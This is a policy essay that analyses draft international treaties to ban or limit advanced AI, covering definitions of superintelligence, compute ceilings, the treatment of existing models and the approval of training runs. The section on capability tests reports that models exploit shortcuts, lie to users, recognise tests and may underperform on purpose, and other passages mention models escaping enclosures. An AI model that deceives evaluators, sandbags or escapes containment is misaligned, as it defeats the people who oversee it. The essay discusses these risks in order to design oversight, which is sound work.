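Scher and colleagues set the threshold for a ban well above the abilities of current chatbots. A leading general model of late 2026 can outperform most people on many written tests, but it makes mistakes on long tasks, and very few people would claim that it could destroy humanity. It is therefore not a superintelligence under Article II, and people could keep using it.

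A narrow system that beats every human at its one task is usually easy to classify too. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, isn't a superintelligence under either draft, because it cannot plan and works in a single domain. Compute limits would not affect it either, since by Aguirre's figures its training took roughly 2 × 10²⁰ operations, a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's.

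A narrow system for designing viruses is harder to classify. It might help a small group create a pathogen that could kill nearly everyone, but it wouldn't meet MIRI's definition, because people would plan and carry out the attack. Miotti's draft would classify it as a dangerous system because of the security risk, and probably as a "highly dangerous" one, although it is far below human level in general ability. Miotti's vague residual category is useful here. Aguirre would also treat an expert virology system more strictly than other narrow systems.

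The worst case is a dangerous system whose tests all look reassuring. MIRI calls its definition operational, which normally means that it can be measured, but nobody can run a conclusive test of whether a system could destroy humanity. The definition also depends on the word "could". The same model might be harmless on an isolated computer and lethal with internet access, money and people willing to help it. A developer could argue that its isolated model wasn't a superintelligence, even though somebody could later connect it. The drafters could close this gap by judging a system by what it could do with any resources it might plausibly obtain.

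### Conditions and tiers

*A Narrow Path* breaks the danger down into specific abilities, which are easier to test for than the ability to destroy humanity but cover much more. The blogger starship006 (2024) argues that the plan's four conditions are fairly costly and that the policies needed to meet them would be unpopular.

Taken literally, the ban on AIs that improve AIs would have the widest effect. Some large technology companies claim that AI writes a substantial part of their code, presumably including code for training models. A comment under the online announcement of *A Narrow Path* limits the ban to "found systems", meaning those produced by mathematical optimisation rather than by a programmer's instructions. The ban would then allow a hand-written program that searches for good training settings, but not a language model that fixes a bug in that program. The distinction is clear,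 but engineers use language models for so much routine work that inspectors could hardly check compliance.

Whether a model meets the condition on breaking out depends on its enclosure, so a mediocre model could escape from a badly configured computer while a much stronger model might fail to escape from a secure one. Aguirre would forbid systems "designed to escape enclosure", along with several other intrinsically dangerous kinds, such as those that replicate themselves or improve themselves without human help. His wording doesn't cover an ability to escape that emerged by accident, as abilities often do in AI. The wording in *A Narrow Path* covers accidents but requires a standard enclosure for testing every model.

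Aguirre argues that anything states prohibit outright should be defined as crisply as possible. He doubts that any existing definition of AGI is clear enough for everyone to agree on whether AGI exists. He therefore uses compute limits to decide what is prohibited, and sorts systems below those limits by autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in one of these needs no permission for training. A system strong in two must be registered with a national authority, and a system strong in all three can't be trained until the authority approves a safety and security plan.

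His examples make the properties easier to apply than Miotti's definitions. He rates GPT-4 as strong only in generality, AlphaFold only in intelligence and a self-driving car in autonomy. But some results are odd. For example, he lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games, as strong in both generality and intelligence, so a system that plays chess and Go would have to be registered.

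The hardest question under Aguirre's scheme is how to classify a leading language model of late 2026. He counts a system as autonomous if developers can "easily" make it do many-step tasks without much supervision. He notes in a table that people can turn language models into agents by adding other software, and he rates o3, a 2025 model, as strong in intelligence. A late-2026 model that companies sell as an agent would therefore probably be strong in all three properties. Aguirre labels that tier "AGI", but its bar is far lower than his bar for full AGI, which no single human could meet.

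Under Aguirre's scheme, a developer who wants to deploy a system in this tier must show that the risk of major harm is guaranteed to stay below a set level. He explains that mathematicians can prove such properties today only for fairly short programs. The scheme does not ban current agents, but it would probably keep them off the market until someone found a way to give the guarantee. Governments that adopted it should expect companies to dispute the meaning of "easily".

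### The presumption clause

MIRI's ban on superintelligence would be almost unenforceable on its own, because inspectors cannot test for the forbidden ability or know a developer's intentions. Under Article II, AI development is therefore "assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence" if it violates the limits in Article IV and the Coalition Technical Body has not explicitly authorised it.

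Suppose inspectors discover that a company has secretly trained a model with 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Under the clause, they need to prove only the number of operations and the lack of authorisation for the treaty to treat the company as trying to build a superintelligence. No one has to examine the model. Without the clause, the company would still have broken the compute ceiling, but it could claim that it was building a translation service.

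The ceiling already makes the run unlawful, so the clause mainly makes the breach more serious, which matters because of the penalties. According to MIRI's summary, states could impose sanctions and restrict assets, and if other methods failed, they could launch narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. Since the treaty would treat the company's aim as settled, a government could not protect a secret data centre by producing documents saying the system was meant for translation.

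The clause is defensible in ordinary cases because developers can ask the technical body to exempt a large model, such as one for medicine or self-driving cars. Few companies with a harmless purpose would hide a large run from inspectors when they could apply for permission. Still, the clause would sometimes treat innocent people as guilty.

The phrase "the limits described in Article IV" includes the ceilings, but it may also include the duty to get approval for runs above 10²² operations. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, a run of 2 × 10²² operations would cost about $14,000. A student who forgot to report such a run could therefore be presumed to be seeking a superintelligence. The drafters should restrict the presumption to the ceilings.

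Approved developers may not be safe from the presumption either. The inspectors who approve runs represent the United States and China, but the presumption clause requires authorisation by the technical body. If the Director-General lowered the ceiling during an approved run, the developer would be over the limit and, on a strict reading, unauthorised. Changing the clause to say "authorised under Article IV" would protect the developer.

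The clause also gives governments a reason to hide the forbidden runs they are supposed to report. Each state promises to prevent any development of superintelligence on its territory, and the treaty would presume that a reported run was such development. A government that reported a run would therefore be admitting that it had broken its promise. The treaty should state that a government that promptly reports and stops a run has kept its promise.

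The drafters don't say whether a developer may rebut the presumption, though "shall be assumed" suggests not. They could allow a defence only for narrow models, since inspectors could confirm from the training data that a model had seen only weather records, for example. Allowing the defence for general-purpose models would bring back the argument about intentions that the clause is meant to end.

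The clause is too weak when a developer stays within the limits. A group might seek superintelligence through a new approach that needs only 10²¹ operations, or by running existing models on an enormous scale to do research. No presumption would apply, so prosecutors would need memos, emails or witnesses to prove the group's aim. A developer might even argue that obeying Article IV shows its aim was lawful. Adding a sentence that says compliance with the limits is not evidence of a lawful aim would remove that defence.

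### "Seek to develop" and "materially advance toward"

Article I of the MIRI draft forbids states to "seek to develop" superintelligence, so a state can break the treaty long before it succeeds. A ban only on success would take effect too late to help. But this wording makes the offence depend on purpose, and a stated purpose is poor evidence of the real one. Scher and colleagues note that many AI laboratories openly aim to surpass humans at all cognitive tasks. After a treaty, one company could delete that aim from its website and continue the same work, while another could keep it there to impress investors but train only small models. The presumption clause makes the first company's stated aim irrelevant once the company exceeds the ceiling, but it doesn't settle whether the second is in breach.

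The article is also unclear about private developers. A state must not develop, deploy or seek to develop superintelligence, but it has to prevent only "such development" by others. A government might claim that it need not stop a private company's early attempts. MIRI's summary describes the duty more broadly, as forbidding a state to permit others to "work towards that end". The article should use the summary's wording.

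The phrase "materially advance toward" covers people who have no such aim. Scher and colleagues include it because nobody knows where the point of no return lies, and a company might cross it by accident while trying to build a better office assistant. On its own, the phrase is very vague, since nobody can measure progress towards an unknown point, and almost any improvement in computing might count.

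The drafters add "as described in this Agreement", which ties "materially advance" to the later articles' rules on training, chips and research. This makes the phrase much more precise, but it doesn't settle whether those articles list every forbidden activity or only give examples. If the list is complete, a lawyer can advise a client, but a new method is allowed until the parties amend the treaty. If the articles only give examples, the treaty covers the new method, but nobody can be sure what else it covers. The definition of "dangerous AI activities" suggests a compromise in which the articles set out the full scope and the treaty's bodies may extend it. The drafters should use that approach for "materially advance" too, and apply any extension only to future work.

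### Using capability tests as a trigger

A ban would be easier to enforce if the treaty replaced these definitions with a test score. Governments could agree, for example, to forbid any model that outperforms experts on a set exam. A model's abilities are hard to predict before training, but testing a partly trained model avoids some of this difficulty. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors can obtain copies of a model during any training run above 10²² operations, and the technical body can pause the run if monitoring shows "worrisome" capabilities or behaviours. The draft does not define "worrisome", so a developer cannot know in advance which results would lead to a pause.

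A fixed score has the opposite problem, because it soon becomes outdated. Aguirre reports that models went from nearly random guessing with GPT-4 to expert level with o1-preview in 2024 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the hardest version of GPQA, GPT-4o scored 56%, o1 78% and o3 88%, while human experts average about 70%. By early 2025, models scored about 90% on MMLU, an older test of 57 academic subjects, and its developer created a harder test called Humanity's Last Exam. A 2023 treaty that used GPQA as its limit would have outlawed o1 a year later, although o1 was plainly not a superintelligence. If the parties had chosen a test that no model could pass, they would have had no evidence that passing it marked the point of danger.

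A score also depends on how much computing the tester allows. Aguirre estimates that o3 used between 10²¹ and 10²² operations on each puzzle in ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning whose puzzles a competent person can solve in 10 to 100 seconds. An H100 chip running at full speed would need 12 to 117 days to do the same. The largest training run that MIRI would allow without approval is also 10²² operations. An inspector who used less computing might see the same model fail and conclude that it was safe. The treaty would have to specify the amount of computing, the tools and the number of attempts, and a developer could then build a model that became dangerous only with more of them.

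A small gain in accuracy per step can also produce a large gain in success on long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and a model completes each one correctly with probability p, it finishes the whole task with probability p²⁰, assuming that errors are independent and that it cannot correct them. It succeeds 12% of the time at 90% per step, 36% at 95%, and 67% at 98%. Aguirre uses this arithmetic to show how reliable people must be, but it also matters for inspectors, because a model that looked far from a limit at one inspection could be well past it at the next after a fairly modest gain in accuracy.

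The strongest reason for caution is that test results may mislead. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that models, especially those trained to reason at length, exploit unintended shortcuts in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to stop them. Shortcuts can make a model look more capable than it is, while deliberate underperformance would make it look less capable. A developer has an obvious motive to train a model to do badly on the official test, since a good result would mean a ban.

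A model may also deceive testers without the developer's help, if it can recognise a test and has learned to behave differently during one. Models already sometimes remark in their written reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. In early 2025, Aguirre gave a 70% chance that scaling up current methods would bring AI to human level at understanding its own situation. That is one physicist's judgement, but if he is right, the largest models would be the hardest to test. Inspecting their parameters would not reveal the deception either.

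Inspectors can reduce the problem by training a copy of the model to do its best on the dangerous task and then testing it again. They could do this under the MIRI draft with the copies that developers must hand over. Miotti's draft gives nobody a right to such copies, so testers would have to rely on the developer or a national government.

A properly supervised test is good evidence of danger if the model designs a working weapon or breaks out of a secure computer, but an inspector learns little if the model fails, because the cause could be a lack of ability, a small testing budget or concealment. A treaty can therefore use tests to tighten its limits but should not relax them on reassuring results alone. Scher and colleagues' pause order uses tests to tighten limits. Miotti does not specify what "compelling evidence" would let his planned agency lift the ceiling. Aguirre sets a stricter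 standard for raising his limit, suggesting that it require provable safety guarantees.

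## Models that already exist

Any compute ceiling also raises the question of how to treat models that developers trained above it before the treaty took effect. Exempting these models from the new rules is called grandfathering. Miotti allows no grandfathering, whereas Scher and colleagues let people keep running old models but limit further training of them.

| Act, for a model above 10²⁴ FLOP that predates the treaty | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
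|---|---|---|
| Running it | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Publishing its parameters | Forbidden | No rule against it |
| Training it further with 5 × 10²² operations | Forbidden | Allowed if inspectors approve |
| Training it further with 5 × 10²³ operations | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The estimate of 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ dates from mid-2025, and the number is growing. MIRI wrote in its May 2026 summary that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ as of 2025, starting with GPT-4. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 165 above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. A constant growth rate between those two figures would put the number at about 55 in October 2026. Extrapolating at the same rate gives roughly 90 to 185 models above 10²⁴ now, but the true number could be higher because more companies can afford the smaller runs.

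Some proposals avoid the problem by setting their limit above everything that exists. No existing model exceeded the 10²⁷ limit when Aguirre proposed it, and a ban on superintelligence alone wouldn't cover any existing model either. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, a September 2026 article, Miotti describes a draft bill for such a ban, which his organisation ControlAI has shared with congressional offices. The bill is much narrower than his treaty because it would let other AI development continue.

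### What a state would have to withdraw

Article II of Miotti's treaty applies to both civilian and military systems. Governments would have to make companies shut down nearly all leading chatbots and delete the models behind them, including backups. Other businesses would lose any product that relies on those models, and armed forces and intelligence agencies would lose their own copies. Websites would have to stop offering the larger open models for download, and everyone who had downloaded one would have to delete it.

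The treaty allows little time for this. It takes effect 60 days after the second state ratifies it, and 30 days after ratification for states that join later. A hospital whose records software relied on a large model would have a month or two to replace it, unless its government delayed ratification. The Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the treaties Miotti drew on, gave states ten years to destroy their stockpiles. His treaty also needs a phase-out period, though it could be much shorter.

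Algorithms have improved enough that developers could probably match a good 2025 model while staying below the compute ceiling, which would reduce the loss from banning older models. However, they could not use the banned models to train new ones.

Enforcement would depend on who holds the parameters. A company that keeps its model private can shut off access within hours, and Miotti cites withdrawing access to the API, the interface through which other companies' programs send requests to a model, as an example of an emergency measure. Withdrawing API access does not affect copies on private computers. At 16 bits each, the roughly 120 billion parameters of gpt-oss-120B take up about 240 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

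Scher and colleagues conclude that governments cannot feasibly stop people from using openly released models, but can stop them from making large modifications. Their conclusion about use is convincing for open models but much less so for private ones, which a government could withdraw with a single order to the company.

Their draft also does not forbid companies from publishing the parameters of private models after the treaty takes effect. A company could release a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, and no government could then recall it. Drafters who reject Miotti's ban on possession should still copy his ban on transfer, at least for models whose parameters are not yet public.

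### The limit on further training

Scher and colleagues classify any training of a pre-treaty model as post-training and cap it at 10²³ operations per run. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, compares thresholds in eight proposals and lists a strict post-training ceiling only for the one by Scher and colleagues.

A ceiling of 10²³ operations would rarely obstruct ordinary fine-tuning except on the largest models, which are also the ones that most need to stay unchanged. By the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, a model with 100 billion parameters could train on about 170 billion tokens, or well over a million books, before reaching the ceiling. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of pre-training compute. The ceiling equals 2% of the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B, but only 0.1% for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations.

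Continued pre-training is a harder case. Suppose a company has used 4 × 10²⁴ operations of a planned 10²⁵ when the treaty takes effect. If the partly trained model counts as an AI "created before this Agreement entered into force", the company may add only 10²³ operations in each further run. Arguing that the model is not created until training ends would not help the company, because it would then still be conducting its first training run, which is already over 10²⁴ operations and has to stop.

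The wording matters more for a small run. A university that has used 4 × 10²³ of a planned 8 × 10²³ operations could use only 10²³ more if its unfinished model already counts as an AI. But it could delete the model, start again and lawfully use the full 8 × 10²³. The drafters should let a developer finish an interrupted run if its total stays below 10²⁴.

A developer might also build a new model partly out of an old one. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of rules for inference, cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that lists reusing components of existing models as one way to obtain frontier capabilities below a training threshold. Suppose a developer copies an old model's parameters into a larger network, adds new ones and trains the whole with 9 × 10²³ operations. Scher and colleagues define pre-training as the run that "initially" optimises an AI's parameters, but this run initially optimises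 only the new ones. Lawyers could therefore argue for either the pre-training ceiling of 10²⁴ or the post-training ceiling of 10²³. The drafters could settle this by treating a run as post-training if it starts from any parameters trained before the treaty.

Many small fine-tunes can be harmless or can get around the limit, depending on whether they build on each other. If a thousand companies each adapt their own copy of an open model with 5 × 10²¹ operations, they use 5 × 10²⁴ in total, but no single model gets much better. If one developer trains the same copy a hundred times with 9 × 10²¹ operations each time, the total is nine times the post-training ceiling, even though no single run is large enough to need approval.

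Adding up successive runs would stop a single developer from exceeding the limit in stages, but with open models a different person may do each run, downloading the latest version, improving it and publishing the result. Later developers cannot tell from the model file how much compute earlier ones used. The treaty could require anyone who publishes a modified model to state the total compute used for post-training since the treaty took effect, and let later developers rely on that figure in good faith.

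Even a perfectly worded ceiling would be hard to enforce at this size. Anyone with the 16 H100s that may stay unmonitored, which cost about $500,000, could download an old model and exceed the post-training ceiling in 73 days. To make this take two years, governments would have to monitor any group of two or more chips. In practice, the ceiling would mainly restrain companies that want to exceed it many times over, because they need large data centres to do so.

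### Training before the deadline

Scher and colleagues' draft has no clause on when it takes effect and no rule on training just before that date. A model finished the day before would be lawful to run for as long as the treaty lasted, which could be decades. The last models trained before it took effect would also be the strongest that anyone could lawfully own, so companies and governments would have good reason to rush their training.

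A data centre with 100,000 H100s, running 16-bit operations at half its rated speed, performs about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations a day. It would pass the 10²⁴ ceiling in under six hours, and could perform 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in the 60-day delay that Miotti allows after the second ratification.

His ban on possession and use removes most of the incentive to rush a model, because a company would have to delete it as soon as the treaty took effect. A company might still rush if it expected its government never to ratify, or if it planned to hide a copy.

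The staged version that Scher and colleagues propose could prolong the rush to train models before a ceiling takes effect, since the United States and China would negotiate the ceiling only in the third stage, after years of preparation visible to developers. The second stage would help in one respect, because the two governments would notify each other before major training runs and so have a record of each other's largest declared models.

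Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also offers some protection, because a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose before ratifying it. Allowing a huge training run would arguably breach this duty. But the duty begins only at signature, and a government could argue that the draft expressly tolerates older models.

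A cut-off date in the past would work better. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 but recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so no country could gain that status by rushing to test one. An AI treaty could likewise let people run models finished before a past date and apply Miotti's ban on possession and use to any later model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The ban would then also cover large models trained by states that stayed outside the treaty for two years before joining.

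Someone would still have to prove when a developer finished each model. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, states have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to bring their larger groups of chips into monitored facilities. A developer could complete a forbidden training run during that period and claim that the model predated the treaty.

The states could prevent this with a register. Each would list its existing models above 10²⁴ and file a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code calculated from the model's file that changes if any parameter is altered. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the parameters, and a company can't file one for a model it has not finished. The parties would treat any unlisted model above the ceiling as new unless its owner could prove otherwise. They would need to start the register when negotiations began, since one opened after the treaty took effect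 would also admit rushed models. The Washington Naval Treaty is a precedent for naming individual items, because it included a table of the ships to be scrapped.

### Whether old models are safe to run

Scher and colleagues' second reason for letting people use old models is that running the models of August 2025 would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. But the draft would exempt every model that existed when it took effect, including any built after August 2025.

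In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, measured in August, up from under 1% in February. In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI claimed to have built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still directing it and setting the priorities.

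Both companies were assessing their own products. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and people still supervise the work that Claude leads. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Outside researchers have found clearer limits. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

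This counter-evidence shows that models cannot yet replace researchers, but the premise is about whether running a model can substantially advance the field. A model could advance the field by taking over much of the engineering while people still choose the questions. A treaty would reduce this effect, because researchers could no longer run large experiments and many would have to leave the field. Even so, the August 2025 judgement no longer seems reliable for the strongest models of 2026.

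An old model can also improve without further training. Scher and colleagues note that somebody might discover a way of prompting that makes an old model perform much better on an important test. Yet their Article XIII lets the Coalition Technical Body evaluate only models produced by declared training or post-training within the treaty's limits. The strongest models, all trained before the treaty, would be exempt from testing unless their owners chose to train them further. The article should cover every model on the register.

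### What a rule on use would need

Scher and colleagues concede that governments would have to control the use of any model that could substantially automate AI development, but they do not draft such controls. There is little in existing law to copy, because *Beyond Training* finds that no current compute-threshold regime attaches any duty to inference.

The draft treaty's research ban is a possible starting point for covering research done by AI. Article VIII forbids prohibited research by "any entity", so a company that had a model do the work would still be in breach. But the article does not mention research by AI, and the checks in Article IX depend on interviewing and tracking people. Article VII lets the technical body monitor chips for "prohibited activities" and gives large-scale training as the example. Adding research by AI as a second example would make clear that inspectors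 may look for it.

*The Closing Window* describes two ways to control how models are used. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as AI research or biological weapons development, or they could check that chips run only approved models. The first approach would let people keep using strong models for everything else, but someone would have to examine what users ask. Forbidden work would also be hard to identify, because an engineer who asks a model to speed up matrix arithmetic might be working on a weather forecast or on a training program.

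Checking for approved models is simpler, because inspectors could compare fingerprints without reading anyone's requests. However, the method works only if the approved models can't do the dangerous work themselves, so the treaty would have to sort existing models by ability. A workable clause would contain at least these rules:

- The technical body tests every registered model for its ability to carry out restricted research, with the tools and computing power that a determined user could obtain.
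- People may freely run models that show little of this ability, until new evidence gives reason to test them again.
- Companies may run stronger models only in monitored facilities, for approved purposes, and must keep records of their use.
- Nobody may publish or transfer the parameters of a stronger model.
- If the technical body cannot verify how a facility uses such a model, the facility must stop running it.

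The rules would work reasonably well for private models, but much less well for strong models that developers have already released. A group of 16 H100s, small enough to escape monitoring, has 1,280 gigabytes of memory and could run a model with a trillion parameters, which takes up 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. If the chips ran at half their rated speed on 8-bit numbers and each token took two operations per parameter, the group could in theory produce nearly 8,000 tokens a second. Real output would be lower because the chips also have to move data in and out of memory, but the group could still do the work of many assistants.

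*The Closing Window* acknowledges that governments would then have to monitor much smaller groups of chips. It concludes that containing dangerous models this way might be prohibitively difficult and that not training them would be far easier. For models that already exist, the nearest equivalent is to keep the strongest ones private. Governments could agree to that before agreeing on a compute ceiling, and it would preserve their ability to control those models later.

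## Approval of training runs below the ceiling

The draft treaties allow supervised training runs below their ceilings. Like Heim and Koessler, LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using thresholds to trigger such scrutiny. The scrutiny may only require a state to regulate large runs, or it may require a developer to notify someone, obtain a licence from its own government, or get the consent of a rival government.

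| Text | Applies from | Duty | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10²¹ FLOP | States regulate developers and users | Each state |
| Annotated text, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | 10²² FLOP | States report each run in advance, and 30 days' silence counts as approval | An international agency |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | States report each run in advance, and developers wait for written consent | US and Chinese inspectors, either of whom can refuse |
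| Scholefield and colleagues | A figure that AI safety institutes would set | Developers undergo audits of their models, security and management | The institutes |
| ControlAI | 10¹⁷ operations per second, for data centres | Operators obtain a licence | A regulator |

The two lowest thresholds are far below those in similar proposals. Scholefield and colleagues report that Robert Trager and others suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ operations, with licences for firms that exceed it, and that the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10²⁵.

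### What each duty requires

Miotti would require states to ensure that anyone developing or using a system above 10²¹ operations can "show" that they follow appropriate safeguards. He lists safeguards such as probabilistic risk assessments and predictions of dangerous capabilities, but only as examples, so a government that asked for a one-page declaration could claim to have complied. He doesn't specify who developers must show their safeguards to, or whether they must do so before training starts.

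The word "using" also makes the duty very broad. Since Miotti's proposal would ban everything above 10²⁴ operations, most useful chatbots that remained legal would be in the supervised range. A dental practice that used one to answer emails would have to show that it followed safeguards. The duty should apply only to developers and to companies that run models for others.

ControlAI, which promotes *A Narrow Path*, proposes licences for data centres above 10¹⁷ operations per second, roughly 100 H100 chips working on 16-bit numbers. Operators would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. Companies that build applications on a licensed model would also need a licence, but would get it automatically unless they significantly increased the model's capabilities. Under *A Narrow Path*, regulators could shut down training runs and permanently revoke licences. The plan depends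 on regulators being independent of politicians, which a rival government would have good reason to doubt when a state licensed its own military laboratory.

Under the conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, safety institutes would test a model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and risk management procedures. The institutes are supposed to be convinced that the risk is acceptable, but states must pause development only when the institutes find that it isn't. This leaves open whether a developer may continue while an institute is unsure, which will often be the case because evaluations are an immature science. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as acknowledging that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

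Scher and colleagues set out the most detailed procedure, for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations:

1. Before the run, the state sends the Coalition Technical Body all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total operations. Staff view the data under supervision, on site or through a secure system, and the facility logs their access.
2. Inspectors from the United States and China, physically present at the facility, check that the code uses only approved techniques. Each can refuse the run or demand changes, and training may start only when both have agreed in writing.
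3. During the run, the technical body may monitor the training and request checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. The developer may make small changes that the technical body approved beforehand, but must report them.
4. If the technical body sees worrying abilities or behaviour, it can order a pause.

The annotated text on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies uses the same thresholds but a much milder procedure. The agency can extend its 30-day period as often as it likes, though states may appeal against excessive delay. American and Chinese inspectors have no special role, and there is no list of approved techniques. The agency keeps information about declared runs to itself unless it finds a violation, whereas the technical body in the MIRI draft shares it with the United States and China. The agency can deny a run if its staff get too little access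 to the data, so the rule would work as a licence granted by default, although the annotators' notes describe it as "reporting but not approval". The 2026 conference version of the paper by Scher and colleagues keeps the stricter rule that runs in this range need approval as well as monitoring.

### What a run at each threshold costs

A run of 10²² operations takes 16 H100s about a week, or 2,800 chip-hours, if they work on 8-bit numbers at half their rated speed. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of $2.50 per chip-hour, it would cost about $7,000. Rental prices change often, but each extra dollar per chip-hour adds only $2,800.

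How a treaty counts operations affects the cost of reaching its compute threshold. A developer who trains on 16-bit numbers needs twice as many chip-hours to reach MIRI's threshold. Under Miotti's definition, the cost of reaching 10²¹ depends on how a treaty body converts operations on shorter numbers into 32-bit operations.

| Limit | Counting rule | Chip-hours | Cost at $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
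| Miotti, 10²¹ | Every 8-bit operation counts in full | 280 | $700 |
| Miotti, 10²¹ | Operations converted by bit length | 1,100 | $2,800 |
| MIRI, 10²² | 8-bit training | 2,800 | $7,000 |
| MIRI, 10²² | 16-bit training | 5,600 | $14,000 |
| MIRI post-training ceiling, 10²³ | 8-bit training | 28,000 | $70,000 |
| Both ceilings, 10²⁴ | 8-bit training, every operation counts in full | 280,000 | $700,000 |

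Scher and colleagues chose 10²² operations partly so that hobbyists would not cross the threshold by accident. That reasoning is fair for people who train on their own computers, but someone who rents chips could cross it for the price of a used car. A doctoral student with a modest grant could cross Miotti's threshold in an afternoon on a few dozen chips. By the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, adapting a model with 70 billion parameters reaches 10²¹ operations after about 2.4 billion tokens of text and 10²² after 24 billion, and many ordinary commercial projects are that large.

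### How many runs would need approval

Nobody appears to have counted the training runs above 10²² operations, but counts of larger models give a rough minimum. In 2025 about 30 models exceeded 10²⁵ operations and between 50 and 100 exceeded 10²⁴, so lowering the threshold tenfold multiplied the count by 1.7 to 3.3. If the same ratio held for two more steps, between about 140 and 1,100 models would have exceeded 10²² by mid-2025.

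The number of runs would be much larger, because those figures leave out routine fine-tuning and most unpublished models. One data centre with 1,000 H100s could complete about 3,100 minimum-size runs a year. A treaty body should probably expect thousands of applications a year, and perhaps tens of thousands.

That workload is manageable in principle. If an American and a Chinese inspector each spent three days on an application, 10,000 applications would occupy about 270 inspectors full time for a year. The delay is a bigger problem for developers. A run of 10²² operations takes 1,000 H100s less than three hours, so a three-day review would last far longer than the training. Many developers would avoid the review by staying just below 10²², which would become the practical ceiling for those unwilling to wait.

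### Refusal without reasons

The MIRI draft gives developers a precise duty that is fairly easy to check, since any run above 10²² without two signatures is a breach. Its rules for inspectors are less precise. Article IV names one ground for denial, insufficient access to the data for technical staff. Otherwise, either inspector may withhold approval without giving a reason, and there is no deadline for a decision. A company could propose a small translation model, use only approved techniques, stay far below the ceiling and still receive no answer.

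Each government could use this power for purposes unrelated to safety. In a tariff dispute, China and the United States could each hold up all of the other's applications. Companies could press their own government to obstruct a foreign competitor. Developers in other countries would be exposed to obstruction by both governments. A French university would need American and Chinese signatures, but France would have no inspector whose consent an American company needed. The draft's carve-outs for safe uses would not reliably prevent this. They can give a run a presumption of approval from the technical body, but that presumption does not bind the inspectors, whose signatures the run also needs.

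The treaty should limit refusals to a short list of grounds:

- the run would exceed the ceiling;
- the code includes an unapproved technique;
- the developer has withheld code or data;
- there is specific evidence that the developer intends a prohibited use.

An inspector acting on secret intelligence could cite the last ground without revealing the source. This would leave some room for abuse, but the technical body could publish how often each country refused the other's runs and on which ground, so everyone could see a sudden rise in refusals during a trade dispute. The draft also needs a deadline, after which an unanswered application would go to the Director-General for a decision.

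### Trade secrets and military data

Inspectors may not remove storage devices or data from the facility. This protects a large collection of training data reasonably well, because nobody can memorise it, but it does little to protect a method. An engineer who reads the code can remember an unusual way of adjusting the parameters, or the proportions in which a company mixes its data, and write them down after leaving. These details may be worth more to a competitor than the data.

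The technical body also shares "information about declared training runs" with the United States and China. If this phrase includes checkpoints, each government would receive working copies of models that the other's companies had trained. The draft should limit the shared information to the size, place, date and general purpose of each run, which would exclude checkpoints and source code.

Military training is a harder case. An American defence agency might want to fine-tune a model on classified intelligence reports with 3 × 10²² operations. Article IV would require Chinese inspectors to be present and the technical body's international staff to have access to the reports. A defence ministry would almost certainly refuse, so the agency would give up the project, keep it below 10²² or hide it. Article VII allows inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities, but it covers monitoring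 of chip use, and Article IV has no matching exception. The draft doesn't specify which article prevails.

Scholefield and colleagues describe an alternative in which each safety institute tests the models developed in its own country and the others accept its results. Officials with the right security clearances could then examine secret data, but China would have to trust an American institute's findings about an American military model. A program that both sides had inspected might eventually help by running inside the facility, checking the number of operations and the techniques, and reporting only whether the run complied. The MIRI draft leaves room for this by allowing staff to review data and code through secure mechanisms. Until such a program exists, drafters have to choose between excluding secret military data from runs above 10²² and trusting each state to supervise its own runs.

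### An estimate that turns out to be wrong

Developers have to estimate a run's total operations before it starts. A serious understatement would be hard to hide because the inspectors already have the code and the data. They can find the number of parameters, count the tokens and apply the usual formula.

The estimate can still become wrong later, because engineers often extend a run when the model is still improving. They only have to change one number in the program. A company with approval for 2 × 10²² operations might continue to 9 × 10²³ without passing the ceiling. The technical body approves "small modifications" to the training procedure in advance, but it is unclear from the draft whether a longer run counts as one. If it does, a developer could ask for a small run that nobody would refuse and then extend it 45-fold.

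An honest developer could also break the rules by extending a run it had planned to keep below the threshold. A university that plans 9 × 10²¹ operations needs no approval. If it later decides to continue past 10²², it can no longer comply, because Article IV requires the report before the run begins. A sensible rule would let the university stop at 10²², report the run and ask to continue. Approval for a run should lapse at the declared total plus a small margin, perhaps 10%, and further training should need a new approval.

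Approvals also need an expiry date. Under the present text, a developer could get several large runs approved and put off starting them. By the time it started them, the technical body might have lowered the ceiling or withdrawn permission for one of the techniques.

### The list of approved techniques

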